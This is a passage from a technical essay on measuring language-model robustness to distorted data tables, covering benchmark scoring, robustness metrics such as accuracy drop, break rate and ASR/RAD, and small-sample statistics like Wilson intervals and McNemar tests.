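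In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) similarly edited the wording of multiple-choice questions in ways meant to preserve the meaning, such as adding typos, splitting words, padding the prompt with extra characters and paraphrasing the question. The results below are average losses in percentage points over six benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Loss from word-level edits | Average loss from all edits |
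|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 3.23 | 1.48 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 5.53 | 4.02 |

Small losses can still change which model scores higher. A single kind of edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Reasoning step by step raised Opus 4.5's accuracy but made it only slightly more robust, reducing its average loss on the three most damaging word-level edits from 2.79 points to 2.38.

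Romanou and colleagues also separate the variation caused by wording from the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. Let *Y* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *D* the question and *P* the version of the prompt. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]) + \mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)]$$

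The first term is the variance of the questions' average scores. The second is the variance across wordings of the same question, averaged over the questions. Suppose a model answers two questions in four wordings each and gets the first right every time and the second right twice. The average scores are 1 and 0.5, so the first term is 0.0625. The variances across wordings are 0 for the first question and 0.25 for the second, so the second term is their average, 0.125. Wording therefore accounts for two-thirds of the total variance. Another model could also score 75% by getting three questions right in every wording and a fourth wrong in every wording, in which case wording would account for none of the variance.

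Edits accounted for about half of the variation in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial models. These shares depend on how much the questions differ in difficulty as well as on how fragile the model is. If all questions were equally hard, differences between them would contribute nothing, and even a slight sensitivity to wording would account for all of the variation.

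A table benchmark can add a harmless variant to each pair, such as the clean table with its columns reordered, to measure how much a model's score drops when a table is changed but not damaged. If a model loses 9 points on the distorted tables and 3 on the harmless variants, about 6 points come from the damage itself. For a set of 50 pairs, this adds only 50 questions per run, and the answer key stays the same as long as the questions don't depend on column order.

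### Scoring the answers

Exact-match scoring is easy to run and repeatable, but it may penalise a model for the form of its answer. If a distortion turns "Paris" into "Par#is" and the model copies the cell unchanged, it gets no credit even though it found the right row. With a normalisation step that strips symbols, the answer would count as correct, but the stray-character items would lose most of their difficulty. The benchmark's makers have to decide whether cleaning the text is part of the task, and then apply the same normalisation to the clean and corrupted runs.

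Long answers are a bigger problem. A model that repairs a table may explain what it changed, and the response will then fail exact match unless the evaluator extracts the answer from it. Wolff and Hulsebos tested two automatic measures that don't require an exact match: SacreBLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings. They generated 175 answers meant to be correct and 175 meant to be wrong by giving a model a single table row, either intact or with the needed value replaced. On both measures, the scores of correct and wrong answers largely overlapped. For a city with 1,375 people, a sentence with the right number scored 0.83 on BERTScore, and one with 45,000 scored 0.81.

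A language model judge did much better. Qwen2.5, in its 32-billion-parameter version, saw the question, the answer and the key, and had to decide whether the answer matched. It accepted 95.8% of the correct answers and 0.8% of the wrong ones. If those error rates are the same for clean and corrupted tables, a true accuracy *a* becomes a measured accuracy of

$$0.958a + 0.008(1 - a)$$

A drop from 90% to 66% would then appear as a drop from 86.3% to 63.5%, or 22.8 points rather than 24. If the judge instead rejected 10% of correct answers on corrupted tables, because it penalized explanations of repairs, the drop would appear as 26.6 points. The 350 test answers can't show whether this happens, since the models had no corrupted tables to repair. Experts would need to check samples of the judge's decisions from both runs, without knowing which run each answer came from.

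Multiple-choice answers avoid the matching problem but make the task easier. On tables of about 8,000 tokens, the small Qwen2.5 model scored about 30 points higher on averages and 60 on subtractions with answer options than without them. In a paired test, options can also reveal the distortion. If a careless calculation gives 10 and the choices are 6, 7, 8 and 9, the model has a reason to recheck the table.

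The number of attempts affects the score too. For the 50-item set, Dutta and colleagues report *pass@3*, which counts a question as solved if at least one of three attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of passing is

$$1 - (1 - p)^3$$

Suppose a model's success rate on single attempts falls from 95% to 60% when the tables are corrupted. Under pass@3, which counts a question as passed if any of three attempts is correct, the scores are 99.99% and 93.6%, so the 35-point drop shrinks to about 6 points. For a weaker model that falls from 40% to 10%, the pass@3 scores are 78.4% and 27.1%, so the 30-point drop grows to 51. Questions with few possible answers are a particular problem because random guesses often pass. On the golf item, which asks whether the United States or Scotland is better, a model guessing at random passes seven times out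 of eight.

The effect is smaller than in these examples if the three attempts tend to agree. Dutta and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of each response, to 0.1, so a model would often repeat the same answer. Publishing the result of every attempt would let readers calculate both pass@3 and the average success rate of a single attempt. The single-attempt rate is closer to ordinary use, since someone with a damaged spreadsheet usually asks once and has no answer key to pick out the correct attempt.

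## Measuring the accuracy drop

After both runs, each pair falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model solved the clean version, the corrupted version, both or neither. Take again a model that answers 45 of 50 questions correctly with clean tables and 33 with corrupted ones. Its pairs might divide like this:

| | Right when corrupted | Wrong when corrupted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
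| Right when clean | *a* = 31 | *b* = 14 | 45 |
| Wrong when clean | *c* = 2 | *d* = 3 | 5 |
| Total | 33 | 17 | 50 |

Clean accuracy is (*a* + *b*)/*n* and corrupted accuracy is (*a* + *c*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of pairs. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus corrupted accuracy, or (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Three other measures use the same counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
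| Accuracy drop | $(b - c)/n$ | 12/50 = 24 points |
| Robustness ratio | $(a + c)/(a + b)$ | 33/45 = 73.3% |
| Break rate | $b/(a + b)$ | 14/45 = 31.1% |
| Share solved both ways | $a/n$ | 31/50 = 62% |

The *robustness ratio* is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. The *break rate* is the share of questions solved in clean form that the model fails in corrupted form. The two would add up to 100% if *c* were zero, but here they add up to 104.4% because the model failed two questions in clean form and solved them in corrupted form. This can happen by luck or because the odd layout led the model to check the table more carefully. Such questions offset broken ones in the accuracy drop and the robustness ratio, but not in the break rate.

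Two accuracies alone don't determine the four counts. With 45 and 33 correct answers, the number of broken questions could be from 12 to 17, for a break rate of 26.7% to 37.8%. The range is much wider for weaker models. In the 50-item set, GPT-5.1 solved 24 questions with clean tables and 20 with distorted ones when given the tables as text and no sandbox. Its break rate could be as low as 17% or, if it solved entirely different questions in the two runs, as high as 100%. Under the same conditions, GPT-5 solved all 50 clean questions and 39 distorted ones, so its break rate must be 22%.

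Some papers report a "flip rate", but they define it differently. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which uses 677 pairs of mathematics problems, counts a flip when the model solves the original problem but fails after names or number formats are changed, which is the count *b*. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts any change of answer, including from one wrong answer to another. Under one kind of prompt change in that paper, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both flipped on about 19.5% of items, but their accuracy fell by 6 and 8 points respectively.

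### How the ratio can mislead

Dutta and colleagues use the robustness ratio to compare models with different clean accuracies. The ratio can favour a model that solves fewer questions in both clean and corrupted form, as these results show. The GPT results come from the 50-item set, with text and no sandbox, and the Gemma results come from the study of the 506-item set.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Drop | Ratio |
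|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 48.00 | 40.00 | 8.00 | 83.33 |
| GPT-5 | 100.00 | 78.00 | 22.00 | 78.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B, original | 32.61 | 30.43 | 2.18 | 93.31 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 55.87 | 39.13 | 16.74 | 70.04 |

GPT-5.1 has the better ratio and the smaller drop, but GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many distorted questions, so it is the better choice for someone with a damaged spreadsheet. GPT-5.1 answered only 24 clean questions correctly, so it had few correct answers to lose. Those may also have been simpler questions, such as lookups, where a model has fewer chances to misread the data.

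The Gemma results compare a small model before and after fine-tuning. Dutta and colleagues fine-tuned it by training it further on clean and distorted tables with worked solutions. In the solutions, the model scans the table for inconsistencies, flags and repairs any fault that matters, and then computes the answer. They put the clean and distorted versions of each table in the same set, either training or test. The fine-tuned scores are averages over five training runs.

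Fine-tuning improved accuracy on both kinds of table, but the ratio and the drop both got worse because clean accuracy rose by 23.3 points and corrupted accuracy by only 8.7. This suggests that training improved Gemma's ability to answer table questions in general more than its ability to repair tables. It doesn't mean that the model became more fragile in use, since the fine-tuned version still answered more corrupted questions correctly than the original. The original ratio of 93.31% is also based on few correct answers. If the test had 92 pairs, as the percentages suggest, the original model solved 30 clean questions and 28 corrupted ones.

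To avoid ratios with small denominators, Dutta and colleagues required at least 30% clean accuracy in the January 2026 analysis of the 50-item set. They considered distortion results uninformative for models below that level because these models typically fail for other reasons, such as a strong bias towards particular table or answer formats. The rule makes sense, but 30% of 50 is only 15 questions. Mistral 7B passed with 16 correct answers, so each distorted question it solved added 6.25 percentage points to its ratio. When the warning prompt reduced its correct answers on distorted tables from five to two, the ratio fell from 31.25% to 12.5%. GPT-5 answered all 50 clean questions correctly, so the same loss would lower its ratio by only six points.

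A percentage threshold also requires a different number of correct answers depending on the size of the set. In a set of 506, 30% requires 152 correct answers. The original Gemma model just passes the 30% rule, while Qwen2.5-1.5B, the other model that Dutta and colleagues fine-tuned, would have failed it with a clean accuracy of 26.09% before training. A ratio does not abruptly become trustworthy between those two scores. The number of clean questions the model solved is more informative to readers than whether it passed a cut-off.

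Researchers in computer vision also use the ratio. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of programs that locate objects in images, describes it as independent of absolute performance and therefore suitable for comparing models. The formula does remove the scale, since falls from 40% to 30% and from 80% to 60% both give 75%. However, the same study found that models with higher accuracy tended to have higher ratios. Better models may be more robust, or they may succeed on a different selection of images, and the ratio alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

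*CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark of damaged charts, combines relative and absolute losses in a single score. If two models both lose ten points, the one with lower clean accuracy ranks as less robust. However, many combinations of clean and corrupted accuracy still produce the same score. *VanillaBench* (2026), which tests models hardened against adversarial inputs, reports the loss in clean accuracy from hardening and the accuracy under attack separately, because the trade-off has two dimensions. Separate reporting is safer for table benchmarks. If one model scores 48 on clean tables and 40 on corrupted ones, and another scores 100 and 78, readers can see that the second is more accurate on both, even though its score drops more.

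### ASR and RAD

*TrustDABench* uses two measures for its answer-preserving changes, such as shuffled columns or added rows of totals. Let *S* be the set of original questions with at least one altered version. For question *i*, $c_i$ is 1 if the model solves the original and 0 if it doesn't, $K_i$ is the number of altered versions, and $\bar{a}_i$ is the share of those versions that the model solves. The first measure, ASR, is a break rate over all altered versions:

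$$ASR = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} K_i c_i (1 - \bar{a}_i)}{\sum_{i \in S} K_i c_i}$$

The second, robustness accuracy drop or RAD, averages the versions of each question before combining questions:

$$RAD = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in S} c_i (1 - \bar{a}_i)$$

Here *N* is the total number of original questions, including those without altered versions. Answers that go from wrong to right don't reduce RAD, so despite its name it isn't an ordinary accuracy drop. If every question had exactly one altered version, RAD would be *b*/*n*. In the example with 50 pairs, it would be 28 points, compared with an accuracy drop of 24.

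The makers applied the changes to questions from two existing data-analysis benchmarks, AIDABench-QA and DABench. Lower is better on both measures, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | ASR, AIDABench-QA | RAD, AIDABench-QA | ASR, DABench | RAD, DABench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11.27 | 5.62 | 9.85 | 7.13 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 11.76 | 6.73 | 6.44 | 4.51 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.78 | 7.18 | 7.56 | 4.83 |
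| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.42 | 7.72 | 9.93 | 6.87 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 16.90 | 7.68 | 7.18 | 4.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.01 | 9.23 | 9.44 | 6.39 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21.43 | 10.30 | 12.16 | 8.50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34.93 | 8.05 | 39.04 | 23.67 |

On AIDABench-QA, Qwen3-30B-A3B has twice GPT-5.5's ASR but a lower RAD because the two metrics use different denominators. ASR divides by only the questions that the model solved in their original form. RAD divides by all 226 original questions, including those the model originally failed, which add nothing to the accuracy loss.

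Dividing RAD by ASR roughly estimates the share of all questions that the model solved and that had altered versions. The estimate is exact if every such question has the same number of altered versions. It is 23% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, or about 52 questions, and 54% for GPT-5.5, or about 123. Qwen lost about a third of its 52 questions, or 18, and GPT-5.5 lost about a sixth of its 123, or 21. The weaker model lost slightly fewer questions in total because it started with far fewer.

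Results from the source benchmark fit this explanation. In *AIDABench* (2026), two variants of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored lowest of eleven models on easy, medium and hard tasks. They solved 15% and 12% of the hard tasks, compared with 51% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On DABench, the same division gives 61% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 68% for GPT-5.5. With similar numbers of questions at stake, Qwen ranks as much less robust on both measures.

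RAD also depends on how many questions the makers managed to alter. Only 152 of the 226 AIDABench-QA questions have altered versions, so RAD could not exceed 67.3% even if a model solved every original question and failed every altered one. On DABench, where 221 of 257 questions have altered versions, the maximum is 86.0%. RAD values from the two sources aren't directly comparable, which is why *TrustDABench* also reports the share of questions that have altered versions.

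The break rate also depends on how the tables are changed. Adding rows clearly marked as non-observations, such as totals, broke the most answers for every model. Reorganising the sheets of an Excel file broke the second most for seven of the eight models. Shuffling rows or columns and replacing headings with synonyms broke comparatively few. Since none of these tables needs repair, the break rate here mostly measures how well a model copes with distractions and unfamiliar layouts.

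### Breaks without corruption

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving any question, whether or not it is corrupted. Out of 50 pairs, it would on average solve both versions of 32, only the clean version of 8, only the corrupted version of 8, and neither version of 2. Its accuracy is 80% in both runs, so the drop is zero and the ratio is 100%. But it fails the corrupted version of 8 of the 40 questions it solved in clean form, a break rate of 20%.

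The cause is selection. The break rate starts from questions that the model solved once, and some of those were lucky successes. In the second run the luck doesn't carry over. If question *i* has a probability $p_i$ of a right answer in either run, the expected break rate without any effect of corruption is approximately

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

When every $p_i$ is 0.8, the formula gives 0.2. If the model always solves 40 of the questions and never solves the other 10, its accuracy is also 80%, but the formula gives 0. An evaluator therefore can't work out the chance part of a break rate from accuracy alone.

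A second clean run can measure it:

1. Run the clean tables once and mark the questions that the model solves.
2. Run the clean tables again with the same settings. The share of marked questions that the model now fails is the control break rate.
3. Run the corrupted tables. The share of marked questions that the model now fails is the break rate.
4. Subtract the control break rate from the break rate.

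In the example, the model solved 45 questions in the first clean run and failed 14 of them when they were corrupted, a break rate of 31.1%. If it also fails 4 of the 45 in the second clean run, the control break rate is 8.9%, and corruption accounts for the remaining 22.2 percentage points. The evaluator must decide in advance which clean run determines the set of solved questions, because choosing the better of the two would reintroduce the effect of luck.

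The same kind of selection affects the 30% threshold. A model with a true clean accuracy of 28% enters the analysis only if it has a lucky clean run, which inflates the denominator of its robustness ratio. Using the clean accuracy from a new run to compute the ratio avoids this.

Some researchers keep only questions that a model has already solved and then try to make it fail. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used one language model to rewrite each problem up to 15 times, stopping when the tested model got a version wrong. As a control, they repeated the original question as many times as they had asked rewritten ones. They report the percentage of previously solved questions that the model failed at least once.

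| Model | Problems | Unchanged | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | GSM8K | 68.00 | 94.00 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | MATH-500 | 78.05 | 88.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8B | GSM8K | 39.33 | 61.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8B | MATH-500 | 42.02 | 62.74 |

These control rates are high because one failure in many attempts is enough to count as a failure. A model that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten has a 72% chance of failing at least once in twelve attempts. A test with one corrupted version per question would produce far fewer chance failures.

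Hou and colleagues conclude that rewriting, rather than repeated sampling, causes most of the failures. Their figures don't clearly support this, since asking the unchanged question produces 64% to 88% as many failures as rewriting it. However, they ran this control at a temperature of 0.6, while the results for rewritten questions come from the main experiment, in which the tested models ran at 0. The control may therefore include more randomness, which would make the effect of rewriting look smaller than it is. In a separate check at 0.6, the models solved 41% to 54% of the rewritten problems they had previously failed, so many of these failures were not consistent.

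At temperature 0, the model will usually repeat its first answer on a second clean run, so the control break rate will be close to zero. But even a harmless edit creates a new prompt and may change a borderline answer. A second clean run doesn't measure this effect, so a harmless variant of each table can serve as a further control.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much this can change a conclusion. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. That looks like sensitivity to gender, but when they merely paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. They then reanalysed an earlier study of medical triage with two Llama models. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 had effects larger than the variation from asking the same prompt repeatedly. Only two of those 14 also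 exceeded the effect of a paraphrase. (With 100 patient descriptions, the tests could have missed small effects.)

Yang and colleagues also found that answers change more often when a paraphrase alters more of the text. On one triage question, answers changed in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and in 14% when it altered 60%. A harmless table variant should therefore change about as much of the table as the distortion does. If a vertical shift displaces one column, moving that column to another position is a better match than shuffling every row.

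Evaluators with more computing power can avoid selecting solved questions by running both versions many times. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) runs the original and altered prompts 30 times each for every question in a statistics test, then compares the numbers of right answers. Across 26 models, the differences centred near zero, as its makers intended for changes that shouldn't affect the answer. With 50 table questions, the same plan requires 3,000 answers per model. Evaluators who already make several attempts per question, as Dutta and colleagues did for pass@3, can start with less computation by using the first clean attempt to mark solved questions, the second as the control and one corrupted attempt for the comparison.

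### Several corrupted versions of one table

When a table has more than one corrupted version, the evaluator has to decide how many times to count its clean result. Suppose table X has four corrupted versions, table Y has one, and each table has one question. The model answers X's question correctly on the clean version and on three of the corrupted versions, but it answers Y's question incorrectly on both versions.

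| Weighting | Clean | Corrupted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair counts once | 4/5 = 80% | 3/5 = 60% | 20 points |
| Every question counts once | 1/2 = 50% | (3/4 + 0)/2 = 37.5% | 12.5 points |
| Mixed: clean by question, corrupted by pair | 1/2 = 50% | 3/5 = 60% | −10 points |

The mixed calculation is wrong because the easier table has more weight in the corrupted score than in the clean one. This weighting makes corruption appear to help, although the model never solved a corrupted version of a table it had failed when clean.

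Clean accuracy on the 506-item set seems to count each clean question once for every distorted version of it. The 506 distorted samples and their clean versions total 824, so 318 are clean. But GPT-5.4's clean accuracy of 83.99% is 425 out of 506, and no whole number out of 318 gives that percentage. Each question therefore has the same weight in the clean and corrupted scores. A question with four distorted versions still has four times the influence of a question with one, and if the evaluator reuses a single clean answer for all four, one lucky answer counts four times.

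Counting every question once, as RAD does in its numerator, keeps a few questions with many altered versions from dominating the result. This is better when the number of versions depends on what a program could change. Counting every pair once is better if the makers chose the versions to represent a particular mix of faults. Either way, the clean and corrupted scores need the same weights.

How to weight the distortion types is a similar choice, but it makes little difference in the 506-item set. GPT-5.4 scored 74.1% overall with text, a sandbox and a warning, and would have scored 75.0% if the nine types had equal weight. The separate scores for each type are much more useful than either average.

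### What to report

The four counts should come first, because readers can calculate every other measure from them. There is precedent for giving several measures together. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) reports the score on altered texts, the loss from the clean score, and a break rate among labels that the model originally got right. For a small table benchmark, a reasonable minimum for each model and condition is:

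| Report | In the example |
|---|---|
| Pairs, and the separate questions and tables behind them | 50 pairs, 50 questions, 50 tables |
| The four counts *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 31, 14, 2, 3 |
| Clean and corrupted accuracy | 90% and 66% |
| Accuracy drop, with its uncertainty | 24 points |
| Break rate and control break rate | 31.1% and 8.9% |
| Solved pairs for each type of distortion | For instance, 4 of 11 vertical shifts |

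Reporting the robustness ratio is optional, since anyone can compute it from the two accuracies, but it should never appear without them. If a set has several versions of each table, its makers should also state how they weighted them. For 50 pairs, the makers can publish a file with the result of every attempt on every question, so readers can check the counts and try another weighting.

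## How much 50 pairs can show

GPT-5.2, given the tables as text and a code sandbox, solved all 50 questions in the set when the tables were clean and 39 when they were distorted. Dutta and colleagues give no error bars for this 22-point drop, which is common. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

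If the experts had written 50 other questions of the same kind, GPT-5.2 might have failed eight or fifteen distorted ones instead of eleven. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a model that answers *S* of *n* questions correctly, the Wilson interval, with *z* set to 1.96 for 95% confidence, is

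$$\frac{S + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{S(n-S)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

For 39 correct answers out of 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 65% to 87%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains that its midpoint is the accuracy after adding about four imaginary questions, half answered correctly and half incorrectly. The Agresti-Coull interval, a simplified version, adds exactly two correct answers and two incorrect ones. This makes the score 41 out of 54 and gives nearly the same range, which can be worked out on a pocket calculator.

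Whether distortion lowered accuracy at all is a separate question, and the exact McNemar test answers it. The test uses only the *b* pairs solved just in clean form and the *c* pairs solved just in corrupted form. If corruption had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

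unless *b* and *c* are equal, in which case *p* is 1. GPT-5.2 got every clean question right, so *b* is 11 and *c* is 0. Eleven coins all land on the same side with probability 2/2,048, or about 0.001. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the drop.

The size of the drop is much less certain. Newcombe's hybrid score method combines the Wilson intervals of the two runs. For 50 out of 50, the Wilson interval is 92.9% to 100%, so the limits of the drop, in points, are

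$$22 - \sqrt{(100 - 92.9)^2 + (87.2 - 78)^2} \approx 10$$

$$22 + \sqrt{(100 - 100)^2 + (78 - 64.8)^2} \approx 35$$

The paired version of the method also has a term for the correlation between the runs, but that term is zero when one run is perfect. The data are compatible with a drop of 10 points and with a drop of 35, and the difference would matter a lot to someone choosing a model for damaged spreadsheets.

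With 50 pairs, a drop of less than 12 points can't be significant at the usual 5% level. If a model solves only the clean version in five pairs and only the corrupted version in none, *p* is 0.06, and with six such pairs it is 0.03. GPT-5.1, given text and no sandbox, fell from 24 correct answers on the clean versions to 20 on the corrupted ones. Even in the most favourable case, with four pairs solved only when clean and none solved only when corrupted, *p* is 0.125.

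### Models that differ by one question

If one model scores 78% on the distorted tables and another 76%, they are one question apart. GPT-5.2's score changed by that much when it had only the file instead of the text. A different set of questions could easily reverse a ranking based on such a gap.

Two models' answers to the same questions are also paired, so the McNemar test works for them. It uses the number of questions that only one model solved, which papers rarely publish, but the accuracies set limits on it. With text and a sandbox, GPT-5.2 solved 39 distorted questions and GPT-5.1 solved 24. If GPT-5.2 solved everything that GPT-5.1 did, *p* is 0.00006. If GPT-5.1 also solved all 11 questions that GPT-5.2 missed, *p* is 0.02. The difference is therefore significant at the 5% level however the answers overlap.

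Accuracies alone don't always show which model is better. On *RADAR*'s tables with missing data, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39 of 53 tasks and o4-mini solved 27, both with code. Depending on how many tasks both models solved, *p* could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.08. A file of results for each question would settle which model is better. The separate Wilson intervals, 60% to 84% and 38% to 64%, overlap slightly, but as Arawjo points out, comparing error bars by eye doesn't answer that question.

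### Subgroups of eleven and four

Given text and a sandbox, GPT-5.2 solved three of the 11 vertical shifts in the 50-item set. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 11 is 10% to 57%, so the model might fail on nearly all such tables or solve more than half of them. evalstats, Arawjo's software package for analysing evaluations, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would leave this group out.

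Even so, a large enough difference is visible in small groups. GPT-5.2 solved all 12 horizontal shifts (interval 76% to 100%). The two groups contain different questions, so the McNemar test doesn't apply, but Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in separate groups, gives *p* = 0.0003. GPT-5.2 is almost certainly worse at vertical shifts than at horizontal ones, at least as these experts made them. The results are not clear evidence of differences between models on vertical shifts, because the best score in the 50-item set is five out of 11, only two more than GPT-5.2's three.

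The 506-item set has 61 vertical shifts, which narrows the range considerably. Opus 4.6 scored 57.4% on them when given text, a sandbox and a warning, with an interval of 45% to 69%.

Fine-tuning experiments can have much smaller test groups, because most of the data goes into training. In the study of the 506-item set, the fine-tuned Gemma model improved from 50% to 95% on stray characters, apparently the most impressive gain of any type. But the scores move in steps of 25 points, which suggests that the test included only four such items. The original model would then have solved two of them. The 95% is an average over five training runs, so probably four runs got all four items right and one got three. At most two items changed from wrong to right in any run, and if the direction of each change were random, two changes would go the same way half the time. The five runs show that the result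 doesn't depend much on chance in a single training run, but they can't show how the model would do on other tables with stray characters.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If distortion made no difference to any of nine types and an evaluator tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be up to 37%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0056 for nine tests. For the 21 combinations of model and input in the 50-item set, the threshold is 0.0024, and GPT-5.2's drop is still significant. Arawjo considers this correction too strict when all comparisons use the same items, because their results are then correlated. A simpler precaution is to name the one or two subgroups of interest before running the models.

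### Why the usual error bars fail

The most common error bar for an accuracy $\hat{p}$ on *n* questions is the Wald interval:

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for model evaluations. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. These standard errors work well with thousands of questions.

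For 39 out of 50, the Wald interval is 67% to 89%, close to the Wilson interval. For 50 out of 50, the term under the square root is zero, so the Wald interval is exactly 100%, which would imply that GPT-5.2 never fails on a clean table. For 47, 48 or 49 correct answers, the upper end is above 100%. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in text written by models, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. For a perfect score on 180 prompts, the Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%, while the Wald interval is again exactly 100%.

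Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 benchmarks of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all, and calculated intervals by several methods. They repeated the experiment five times.

With 100 questions, the CLT's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also performed poorly. It draws new samples from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the sample averages. After a perfect score, every new sample is perfect too, so the bootstrap fails in the same way as Wald. The Wilson interval came close to its target even for small sets. So did a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all accuracies as equally plausible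 and updates this with *S* correct answers out of *N*:

$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1 + S,\ 1 + N - S)$$

The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. For 39 out of 50 it is almost identical to the Wilson interval, and for 50 out of 50 it starts at 93%.

Bowyer and colleagues call the poor coverage "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for 100 questions, where a 95% interval misses 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Their simulation also favours their Bayesian method because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. To check this, they also simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad, without changing the method's uniform assumption. The Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the CLT ones, especially in small sets. The Wilson interval's good results don't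 depend on any such assumption.

For paired results, Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian interval they tried had coverage well below its target on small sets. Their Bayesian alternative models the two accuracies and the correlation between them. It draws 10,000 combinations of these three values, weights each by how well it fits the observed pairs, and computes the interval for the difference in accuracy from the weighted draws. They designed it to compare two models, but it also suits clean and corrupted runs because a hard question tends to be hard in both.

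They agree that the CLT is good enough when its assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance whether a set is large enough, and that the alternatives are no worse for large sets. Work from 2026 largely supports their warning. In Anglin's simulations of text classification, the Wald interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate methods, and Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

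However, Arawjo reports that a Bayesian method for paired right-or-wrong results, apparently the one from Bowyer and colleagues, deteriorates beyond about 125 items. This is likely because a larger set rules out most of the method's 10,000 random combinations, so only a few carry any weight. If so, the method would suit the 50-item set but would need more combinations for the 506-item set.

### Items that share a table

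All these calculations treat the items as independent. But if a model misreads a table's headings, it may fail every question about that table, and four failures on the same table would provide little more evidence than one. The 506 distorted items come from 316 tables. *RADAR*'s 2,980 instances come from 53 tasks, drawn from 27 source tables.

The *design effect* estimates how much this matters. With *m* items in each group and a correlation of *ρ* between results in the same group, *n* items are worth

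$$n_{eff} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If *ρ* is 0, every item counts fully. If *ρ* is 1, only the number of groups matters.

Miller's figures for MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, suggest a realistic *ρ*. The standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary between samples, was 0.86 points when he ignored the groups and 1.62 points when he accounted for them. The squared ratio is about 3.5, which implies a *ρ* of 0.28. Accounting for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, the reading test, where many questions share a passage.

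The table below applies the formula to the two table benchmarks, using their average group sizes.

| Items | Groups | Worth if *ρ* = 0.1 | Worth if *ρ* = 0.28 | Worth if *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 506-item set | 316 tables | 477 | 433 | 316 |
| *RADAR*, all 2,980 instances | 53 tasks | 457 | 181 | 53 |

*RADAR* may give less information about a model's average accuracy than the 506-item set does, despite having six times as many items. Very unequal group sizes would lower the figures further. *RADAR*'s main comparison between types of fault avoids most of the problem because it has about one instance per task for each type. Its study of table size has 720 instances but only ten tasks. Comparing short and long versions of the same task removes differences in difficulty between tasks, but length might have a different effect on ten other tasks.

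For an accuracy drop, the groups affect the differences within pairs. Let $d_i$ be 1 if pair *i* breaks, −1 if the model solves only its corrupted version, and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar{d}$ be the average, which is the accuracy drop. Miller's clustered standard error for paired results is then

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} \left( \sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar{d}) \right)^2}$$

where *c* runs over the tables. Take the earlier example with 50 pairs, of which 14 break and two go in reverse, for a drop of 24 points. If each pair has its own table, the standard error is 7.2 points and the normal-approximation interval for the drop is 10 to 38 points.

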